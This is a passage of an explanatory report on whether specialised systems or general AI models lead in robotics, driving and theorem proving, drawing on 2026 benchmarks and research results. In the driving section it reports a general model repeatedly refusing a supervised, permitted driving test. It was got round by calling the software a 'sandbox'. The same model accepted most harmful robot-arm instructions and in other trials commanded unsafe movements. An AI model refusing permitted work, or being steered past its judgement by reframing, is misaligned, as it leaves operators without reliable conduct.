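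Generalist also reports long runs without human intervention, including more than 1,800 packed blocks and 86 folded T-shirts. If each attempt is equally likely to fail, 1,800 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 600. The T-shirt run shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 29. Either estimate would be too optimistic if the company picked its best run. Even a 99% success rate may be too low for a busy line, because GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds and would spoil roughly three an hour.

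GEN-1 is a specialist in that it learned from physical work rather than from everything on the internet. But the same base model can learn to fold boxes or sort car parts, so it is much broader than a conventional factory program. For simple jobs at a fixed workstation, its results favour the view that specialist systems will come first. They are weaker evidence about homes, where a robot has to understand requests about objects that weren't in its training data.

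### Unfamiliar homes

A robot that works well in its developers' kitchen may have learned only that kitchen. The π0.5 team tested this by varying the number of homes and other locations in the training data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of examples the same. Performance generally improved with more locations. With 104, the robot did about as well in new rooms as a version that had trained in those rooms. A model trained only on data from the 104 locations, without the rest of the training data, did much worse.

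The team also tested its robots in three real homes, where they put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. It ran ten trials of each task and found that the robots consistently succeeded, but it gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%, though the user would still have to finish the job.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, used a stricter test for its Helix 2.5 model in October 2026. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that the robot had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 homes around San Francisco where Figure had collected no training data. It completed the whole task, which was required for success, 56% of the time. An otherwise identical system without the new training on human activity succeeded 8% of the time.

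This comparison is stronger evidence about the cause than the change from GEN-0 to GEN-1, because Figure changed only one thing. Recordings of people gave the robot most of its ability to work in new homes. But with a 56% success rate, Helix 2.5 is far from solving even these three chores without limits, though almost any adult can do them.

### New robots and new tasks

Robots differ in arm length, gripper shape and how their joints bend. If each new robot needed its own data, progress on one would do little for the rest. To help address this, a group of laboratories pooled recordings from many robots in 2023 into a public dataset called Open X-Embodiment, which the π0.5 team later included in its training data.

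In a harder test, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on folding a T-shirt with a pair of large industrial arms called UR5e. Most of their laundry recordings came from small, light robots, and none came from the UR5e. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who had never tried the task on that machine. It also used a different technique from the operators of the small robots, gripping the cloth from directly above instead of tilting the gripper.

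The people in the comparison had to fold the shirt through an unfamiliar machine, though they could easily have done it by hand. The result shows that π0.7 can transfer a skill as well as a skilled operator can on a first attempt, not that it folds as well as a person does by hand.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The variety of its data matters more than the volume. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of the robot recordings, performance on new tasks fell much further than when they removed a random fifth. They acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because the training data is so large that it may include similar ones.

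People can also teach a robot by telling it what to do, but only if it has a language model. Nobody had collected robot recordings of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, so a person talked π0.7 through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used these instructions to train the part of the system that chooses each next step, and the robot could do the job without a coach.

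GEN-1.5, which Generalist released in August 2026, can learn a task by being shown it. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports results on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time. Ten training steps on five minutes of examples raised this to 83%. Generalist calls the tasks simple, but if the trend continues, people may be able to set up a robot for a new job in minutes.

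Google has tied its robots more closely to its general models. Its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). It breaks a request into steps, and a vision-language-action model carries them out. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that a smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, but gives no success rates. A general model can sometimes direct a robot without a vision-language-action model. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had GPT Astra choose from a humanoid's ready-made skills.

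### The data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable stock of robot data exists. Potter notes that the 2020 model GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and that the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of good, accessible text at about 300 trillion tokens.

We can put text and robot data on a common scale by converting text into reading time. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through roughly 20,000 tokens an hour:

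| Data | Approximate hours |
|---|---|
| π0.5's recordings from mobile robots in homes | 400 |
| GEN-1's recordings of people | 500,000 |
| One day of driving by Tesla's customers | 4.4 million |
| GPT-3's training text, as reading time | 15 million |
| All good, accessible text, as reading time | 15 billion |

The comparison is rough, because an hour of video contains far more detail than an hour of reading, though much of that detail is repetitive. It still shows how unusual driving is. Tesla's customers bought cars that they could drive themselves, and in under three hours they produce as many hours of data as GEN-1's entire dataset. Few people will buy a household robot before it can do useful work, so robot companies have to pay for most of their data.

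Teleoperation is the most direct way to collect robot data, but each hour of data requires a robot and a person. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. Potter adds that the controls are clumsy and that only a fraction of the recordings may be usable. Even so, datasets are growing, and *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model that learned from over 100,000 hours of real-world movements.

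Recording people is cheaper and can be scaled up much faster. Fox reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to Figure's dataset each week and add about 35 minutes of activity every second. That comes to about 350,000 hours a week, or four hours per person. At this pace, Figure would need about ten months to collect as many hours as it takes to read GPT-3's training text. The gap looks much smaller if human recordings can replace robot ones.

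Data from people can't entirely replace robot data, because a person's hand and a robot's gripper move differently. Generalist still needed an hour of robot data for each of GEN-1's tasks. There is other evidence that skills transfer from people to robots, though. NVIDIA found that its humanoid model GR00T N1.5 succeeded with new objects 15% of the time at first, and 55% after further training that included videos of people handling those objects.

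Simulation could give robots unlimited practice without damaging real objects, but cloth, liquids and sticky surfaces are hard to simulate accurately. NVIDIA also uses a model to generate artificial robot recordings, which gave GR00T N1.5 some ability to perform 12 new kinds of action. Generalist trained GEN-1.5 without simulated data, yet found that a simulated demonstration could show the model what to do with a real robot. Simulation may therefore be useful for specifying tasks even if it is a poor substitute for training on real robots.

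Robots that already work for customers could eventually supply training data the way Tesla's fleet does. Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, gave Physical Intelligence its recordings. When Physical Intelligence included them in the early training of its π0.6 model, human interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated failures to grasp the cloth fell by 42%.

### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

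More data may not help if it leaves out touch. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in 2025 that humanoids won't learn dexterity by watching people. Human hands depend on touch, and video doesn't record how hard the fingers press or when an object begins to slip. Teleoperation has a similar weakness. Potter notes that operators often can't feel what the robot is holding, so their recordings may be poor examples of delicate work.

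π0.7 shows that robots can do quite a lot without touch. Its inputs are images, joint positions and a prompt, with no readings from touch sensors, yet it can peel vegetables, make espresso and fold laundry. But this doesn't fully answer Brooks. People demonstrated these jobs through robots, which means that they could do them mostly by sight. Jobs that people can do only by feel, such as finding a key at the bottom of a full bag, would rarely appear in the data.

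Better equipment may help with such jobs. People who wear Generalist's recording devices can feel what they are handling, and the company says their movements are faster and more fluid than those produced by teleoperation. Figure's latest robot has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. Google's Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand, but Parada says the company is still working towards human precision and speed.

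Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that robot data will soon catch up with the text available to language models. He recommends conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so that they can collect data while they work. Warehouse companies already do something similar with learned models.

The dexterity objection also weakens the general-only answer. If touch is what's missing, a model trained on everything written about kitchens will still lack it. General AI could help design better sensors or plan the data collection, but people or robots would still have to handle real objects. A model might therefore be able to do almost any office job years before a robot can reliably clean a kitchen.

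### Robots at work

Commercial robots mostly work in places where somebody has limited the variety. Fox reports that Figure's previous humanoid handled more than 90,000 components at a BMW factory and contributed to over 30,000 vehicles, or about three components per vehicle. Figure trained its earlier systems on data from the places where they would work. The BMW deployment is evidence that a humanoid can do factory work, but it doesn't show that the robot could work in another factory without new training.

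Ultra's robots pack real orders in American warehouses. With π0.6, one ran for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, and people stepped in for the rest. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports a packing rate of 165 items an hour. It also reports 92% autonomy for a Weave robot that folds clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time, so people would help that robot for about 38 minutes in an eight-hour day. If Ultra measures autonomy the same way, its robot needed about 17 minutes of help.

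Neither packing nor laundry meets the standard for solving a task within limits, because the robots don't work unattended. Waymo's cars also get remote help, but only in about 4 of every 100 rides. The packing and laundry robots may still save money, since one person can help several of them. A mistake also does much less harm than on a road. A badly folded shirt can be refolded, so companies can use these robots at success rates that would be unacceptable for a car.

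Promotional videos are a poor guide to how much human help robots need. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from humanoid makers in October and found that only three, all from Figure, were labeled as autonomous. Five had no such label, one was partly labeled, and the outlet couldn't check the last. Viewers can't count an unlabeled video as evidence of autonomy, though a missing label doesn't mean that somebody was steering the robot.

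More companies will probably be able to try these systems. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload their own recordings, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. Customers' robots could then supply the varied experience that developers now pay for. At first, though, much of it will probably come from warehouses and laundromats, so robots will learn a lot about handling parcels and shirts but little about working in unfamiliar kitchens.

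## What can a general model do in the physical world without training for the task?

Robots that pack parcels and fold laundry learned to do so largely from recordings of physical work. If only general AI can solve narrow autonomous systems, such training should eventually become unnecessary, because anyone could connect a capable enough model to a robot or a car and tell it what to do. Several groups tried this in 2026. In July, the best models almost never finished a simple job with a robot arm. By October, a newer model could reliably pick up rigid objects and put them down elsewhere, and it had driven a car round a cone course at less than walking pace.

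In these tests, nobody trained the model further for the task. But developers don't publish everything that goes into a model's general training, so outsiders can't rule out that it included robot recordings or driving videos.

### Controlling a robot directly

The broadest test came from Anthropic in July. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave twelve models from five companies a range of bodies to control. These included simple balancing toys, a simulated robot dog with 12 joints, a simulated humanoid with 29, a simulated arm in a kitchen and a real robot dog. They also varied how much of the work the model had to do itself:

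- In direct control, the model chose each movement or motor force.
- In code control, it wrote a program that read the sensors and moved the robot.
- In training, it designed the rewards and the network for a controller, which then learned by trial and error.
- In supervision, it gave instructions to a controller that somebody had already trained.

A legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second to stay upright, and the models made between 0.2 and 0.4. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while a model worked out its next action. They didn't pause it for the arm, which has a fixed base and won't fall over between actions. The results for legged robots show what the models could do if they were several hundred times faster.

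The overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. It averages very different measures across the bodies and tasks, so it isn't a success rate. When models controlled the arm directly, they attempted tasks such as "put the plate on the stove" and received a new image and readings from the gripper's force sensors after every movement. Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 5.5% of its attempts. Many models never succeeded, though newer ones got further before failing.

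No model stood the humanoid up from the floor by any method, although newer models were better at keeping it balanced when it started upright. The robot dog was easier, and three Claude models wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. But when the dog started on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it onto its feet.

### Supervising a trained controller

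The general models did much better when a trained controller suggested the movements. Berman and colleagues paired them with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, and the general models could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed.

On 40 familiar kitchen tasks, every pairing of a general model as supervisor with MolmoAct did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest general model, overrode MolmoAct more often than it should have and finished behind Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which accepted more of MolmoAct's proposals.

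The researchers then tried three new tasks that MolmoAct had never completed on its own. Some older models accepted its proposals about as often as before, even though they were now bad. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 accepted far fewer and had some success, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The pattern still makes sense, because a supervisor can add little when the trained controller usually succeeds.

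A larger experiment in October fits this pattern. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, with Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The tasks came from RoboDojo, a difficult set of simulated jobs for two arms:

| Who controlled the arms | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| π0.5, with Astra setting its goals but not checking its movements | 5.8% |
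| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra, checking and correcting π0.5's proposals | 25.8% |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra, after studying demonstrations and with π0.5 making proposals | 54.2% |

Supervision now beat the trained model alone by a wide margin. Astra is a stronger model than those in Anthropic's test, but π0.5 also failed more than nine times in ten on these tasks, which left a supervisor much more to correct. In the last two rows, even a controller that was nearly useless by itself added 24 percentage points to Astra's success rate, which favours the mixed answer over the other two.

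### How far GPT-6 Astra gets alone

Astra's results are the best evidence so far that only general AI will solve narrow autonomous systems. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Astra choose every movement in 2,100 RoboDojo trials, with only conventional software to turn its targets into joint angles. It averaged 22.5%, ahead of all 40 trained robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.9% with the same tools. If physical skill can rise that much from one general model to another, collecting robot data may matter less than robotics companies think.

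The average hides a lopsided set of abilities. DM0.5 is the best of the trained models:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Varied objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra could arrange number blocks to solve an equation, which no trained model managed to any useful extent. But it built a tower only 2% of the time, against 79% for the best trained model. In one attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained models, because Astra also received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it.

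More time helps a lot in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra's success rate on RoboDojo reached 81.9% when it had demonstrations to study and could make up to ten times the usual number of movements. The extra movements let it detect a failed grasp and try again, but an average attempt took more than three hours. On an easier set of kitchen tasks that it almost always completed, each attempt still took nearly an hour and cost about a dollar.

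A real robot can't keep trying freely, because a bad movement may break something. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) also reports that Astra knocked over nearby objects and pushed robot arms to their joint limits.

The October study got better results on eight real robots, with a person holding an emergency stop and normally an hour for each trial. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing a rigid object. It also moved a spare arm so that the arm's camera could see into a vase, which people rarely demonstrate when they operate robots remotely. But it failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three robots, and reached a target in only 9 of 23 trials on one wheeled robot. *VICTR* (2026) similarly found, in a small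 trial, that Astra plans well but that trained models are still better at carrying out the plan.

### Writing the robot's software

Anthropic used a robot dog to test whether a general model could write a robot's software rather than control the robot directly. In the first phase, in August 2025, *Project Fetch* (2025) split eight researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Both had to program the dog to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

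| | Time for the four tasks that everyone completed | Lines of code written in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The tasks included reading the robot dog's camera and lidar. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 had got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie and colleagues say Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics in between, so the gain came from general progress.

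Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program positioned the robot dog behind the ball to push it back, but controlled the pushes too poorly to succeed. The human teams' programs had also failed, although people could fetch the ball by steering the dog with a controller after some practice. One researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the equipment wasn't the obstacle.

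Project Fetch is better evidence that general AI can write programs to control robots than that it can control them directly. Claude did its slow thinking before the dog moved, and its finished program could then react far faster than Claude could. Similarly, in Anthropic's July tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote good programs for balancing the simulated dog but did badly when they had to set its motors themselves. Astra takes seconds to choose one arm movement, but Zhang and colleagues had it write a program that sends commands to a pair of simulated hands at a piano 20 times a second.

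However, Claude only had to connect to the dog's existing software, which already handled walking. Writing a controller for a new body is harder, as the humanoid that never stood up shows. Opus 4.7 was also far from general AI, so its success supports the mixed answer rather than the general-only one.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a benchmark by its partner Andon Labs in which models wrote software for a drone that had to find a person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and set a baseline for each, using algorithms its staff had written with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5's best runs matched or beat the baseline on four parts, and its average performance did so on three. On the real drone, its software followed the person more closely than the baseline software did. But the model still couldn't turn video of the office into an accurate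 three-dimensional map, and the drone flew into a wall where the model's software had placed a doorway.

### On foot in Hong Kong

Finding the way is also the main difficulty outdoors. *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built a simulation of Hong Kong from the government's three-dimensional maps and had 12 general models walk through it. Each model saw the street from eye level and could open a map that showed its position but no route. The simulation paused while the model decided what to do. Human testers had completed every task within the same 150-step limit.

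| Test | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is nearby | 75–94% correct |
| Judging the direction of a landmark (25% by guessing) | 23–58% correct |
| Reaching a nearby destination | 15–81% success |
| Reaching a destination several streets away | 0–5% success |
| Reaching a destination among moving pedestrians | 0–4% success |
| Colliding with a pedestrian in that test | 76–90% of attempts |

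The models usually set off in a sensible direction, and more than half of the long walks ended closer to the destination than they began. When a hedge or barrier blocked the way, the models often kept walking into it instead of looking for a footbridge. When a notice said a path was closed, most models respected the closure in fewer than a third of their attempts, even though the map also showed the closure.

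We can infer rather little about driving from walking tests. Navigation software gives a car its route, which UrbanGround deliberately withheld, and lanes determine much of what a pedestrian has to work out from the surroundings, so a car wouldn't need much of what the models lacked on long walks. But driving is much harder in other ways. A walker can stop at any moment and seldom causes harm by bumping into someone, whereas a driver has to judge the speed of other vehicles and act while traffic keeps moving.

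The collision rates don't apply to driving either. A model got a new view only after each movement, which could last up to two seconds, so it couldn't react to anyone who stepped in front of it during a movement. A car that updated its view so rarely would be dangerous however well its software interpreted the street.

### At the wheel of a Corolla

The most direct test of driving is *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), which had general models drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla in a parking lot. A device fitted to the car let each model see through forward-facing cameras and set the steering and speed. The course was a 127-metre corridor of cones with three turns. A person sat behind the wheel with a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation, so it could learn from its mistakes. The car kept moving while the model was thinking.

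| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Typical time to choose a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

The percentages show how far along the course the car got. Astra took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to finish, averaging about one mile an hour. A person would need less than a minute. Astra improved by slowing down near the bends and checking the cameras 33 times instead of 13. After one failed attempt, Sol correctly described its mistake and how to fix it, but then drove to nearly the same spot and failed again.

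Each model had only one conversation, so the ranking could easily change. The course also had no traffic, signals or pedestrians, so it tested steering more than driving. Driving also requires knowing the rules of the road, and *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, 2025) found that general models had only limited knowledge of them without further training, though newer models may do better.

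A general model may also refuse a task that it is able to do. During development Astra often refused to steer a real car, and telling it about the licensed driver and the earlier safe runs only made it refuse sooner. It drove reliably after the team cut most reminders of the physical stakes from its instructions and named the software a "sandbox". Yet in a test that Ramabadran and colleagues cite, Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. A company that used such a model to drive a vehicle would have to make sure that it refused when it should and only then, a problem that a network trained only on driving doesn't have.

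### What faster models would fix

Some of these failures come from slow thinking. The delays look much worse at the speed of ordinary traffic:

| System | Time between decisions | Distance covered at 30 miles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in the Corolla | 22.2 s | 298 m |
| GPT-6 Astra in the Corolla | 4.9 s | 66 m |
| EMMA, Waymo's research model | 0.33 s | 4.5 m |
| A trained driving model, slow part | 0.2 s | 2.7 m |
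| The same model, fast part | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |

The last two rows describe *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), which splits the work between a part that reasons and a part that steers. Astra would have to be about 25 times faster to keep up with the reasoning part and 100 times faster to keep up with the steering part. Gains of that size are plausible within a few years, and they would remove several of the problems above. In the Corolla, Astra typically steered from an image taken four metres back, which wouldn't have happened with a faster Astra. Fable's car wouldn't have kept stopping between commands, which made it slow to turn the wheel, and a household robot wouldn't take an hour over a simple job.

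Faster responses would not fix the other failures, because they also happened when the models had all the time they needed. UrbanGround paused for every decision, and the models still got lost. In the Corolla, Sol answered almost as quickly as Astra but never passed the first corner. In 8 of the 11 attempts on that course, the model saw the cones but put the lane on the wrong side of them. Having an hour per trial did not help the models insert a plug.

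Keeping track of where the robot has been and where it is now seems to be the deepest of these problems. Every model that Berman and colleagues tested on the real robot dog failed to steer it once round an office corridor. Some missed the turning, and others wrongly concluded that they had already turned. In simulation, Mythos Preview learned a short course after one practice run, but on a longer one neither it nor Opus 4.7 finished a single trial after twenty. Giving the newer models more time to reason didn't help much, except for Mythos Preview, whose score on the navigation tasks rose from 40 to 54 out of 100 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

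Simple instruments helped more. A compass reading improved navigation for every model and setting tested, and a cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point raised Mythos Preview's success with the arm from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. If a general model often fails for lack of a measurement that a cheap sensor can supply, specialised parts could make up for some of its weaknesses long before it overcomes them itself. Driverless cars already have software that locates them precisely on a map. That software wouldn't have solved the Corolla's problem with the cones, though, because working out where the lane goes is part of driving.

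## Did specialised provers or general models master theorem proving?

General models now lead in theorem proving, although specialised provers reached the level of an Olympiad medallist first. General models took the lead within about two years, much faster than any change in driving or robotics. Their lead may seem surprising, because proofs have fixed rules and a computer can check them exactly, as with the games that AlphaZero mastered without general knowledge.

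### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that an expert can fill in, but a proof in Lean has to include every step. For example, a person might start by stating in Lean that if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*. Lean displays what remains to be proved, called the goal, and the person changes it by entering commands called tactics. One tactic uses the definition of "even" to replace *a* with *m* + *m* and *b* with *n* + *n*. The goal is now to find a whole number that makes *m* + *m* + *n* + *n* when added to itself. The next tactic supplies *m* + *n*, and a routine for simple algebra confirms that it works.

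A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof against Lean's logical rules. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance depends only on this check, so the tactics can come from an unreliable AI. Provers can also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have written in Lean.

The kernel could contain mistakes too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers on a proof, and Breitner wrote one that has a formal proof that it can't accept a false result, assuming standard set theory. Checkers can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to read it.

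Because Lean checks proofs exactly, developers can reward a model during training for every proof Lean accepts, without paying anyone to grade the proofs. When the model is in use, they can discard every attempt Lean rejects.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean. People had written few problems in Lean for it to practise on, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million from ordinary prose. Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because it only had to prove or disprove the Lean version.

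AlphaProof treated proving as a single-player game, with the remaining goals as the position and the tactics as the moves. A neural network suggested tactics and estimated how far each position was from a finished proof. A search algorithm used these estimates to choose which lines to follow. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data for the network, which then made better suggestions on harder problems. When AlphaProof couldn't solve a contest problem, it generated many variations, such as special cases, trained on those and tried the original again.

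AlphaGeometry 2, a still narrower system, handled geometry. In such systems, a hand-built engine derives every fact it can from the points and lines in the problem (Ju and Dong, *AI for Mathematics*, 2026). The engine can't introduce new objects, which many geometry proofs need, so a language model suggests an extra point and the engine starts again. Developers trained the language model on artificial proofs that the engine had helped to generate. This works very well, but the engine handles only geometry, and Ju and Dong note that such designs may not transfer to other areas of mathematics without substantial changes. They also cite a program that reaches a similar level without a language model by picking extra points with simple rules, such as midpoints and reflections.

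At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, the two systems together earned 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. No general model of the time came close to that score. However, Jiang and colleagues note that experts first had to translate the problems into the systems' formal languages. AlphaProof also took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

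AlphaProof's result only partly supports the view that narrow systems will be solved before general AI. AlphaProof was a narrow system, but it practised on problems that Gemini, a general model, had translated, and its own network began as a language model trained on text and code.

### General models working in prose

A general reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. It may test small cases, or follow an idea until it fails and then try another. Developers train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a number or the output of a program. This training doesn't require Lean, and it also improves the model's programming.

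In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that such a model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems, enough for gold. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, so nobody had to translate anything. They worked within the contestants' time limit, and people had to grade their proofs.

Specialised provers had not fallen far behind. Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, also reached gold level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on Olympiad problems, so its result didn't come purely from general training. General models pulled ahead more clearly in 2026, when they began to settle famous research problems.

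### The research results of 2026

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when one polynomial map can reverse another. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, another mathematician suggested the problem, and several independent mathematicians verified the disproof. This is the clearest case of a general model doing mathematics, because the same model also wrote drone software in Project Pilot.

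OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, followed on 8 September. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the debate it started about how much credit belonged to people. According to Scientific American, the AI used an approach called "forcing", which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also been working on the problem for almost a year with the general models behind Claude and Codex, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

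People contributed much less to the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To get the permanent, we choose one number from each row and column, multiply the chosen numbers, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is calculated the same way, except that half the products are subtracted. This allows so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant quickly even for a large table. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

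*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) explains that the best lower bound on the number of steps needed to compute the permanent of an *m* × *m* matrix had stayed at about *m*² log *m* for more than 40 years. In November an internal research version of Claude proved that the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of *m*. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), Claude also wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Because two companies' models solved the problem independently, the first proof is less likely to have been a lucky exception.

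Work on the Riemann hypothesis involved much more human guidance. The hypothesis states where the zeros of the zeta function lie, and so how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to attempt it. The model failed, but raised a lower bound in a closely related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

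Alpöge released a proof three months later, after months of work with Claude. He chose the approach, which combined two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting. Claude carried out much of the argument, including parts in fields where Alpöge had little expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So general models can already produce many results with little guidance, but the most famous result of the year came from an expert and a model working together.

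Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as enormous and available only in Lean. It runs to 17 million lines. A version in prose would take about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yet mathematicians accepted it within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the two groups then certified the result on four grounds:

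- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Without Lean, a 60,000-page argument from an AI would have been nearly worthless for years, because nobody could have ruled out an error in it. But Lean doesn't help people understand the argument. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, that still relies on 13 hypotheses it doesn't prove outright.

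What kind of model produced these results is less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI present their internal systems as versions of general models, but haven't disclosed how much extra mathematical training the systems received. The Jacobian result is better evidence about general models because it came from a model that customers use for other work.

### A simple loop around a general model

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested in *h1* how much specialised design a general model needs to write proofs in Lean. They built a simple harness (the tools, context and control loop around a model). Theirs leaves the proof strategy to the model, whereas other harnesses prescribe one, for example by making the model write a plan, split the theorem into smaller ones and give each to a separate agent.

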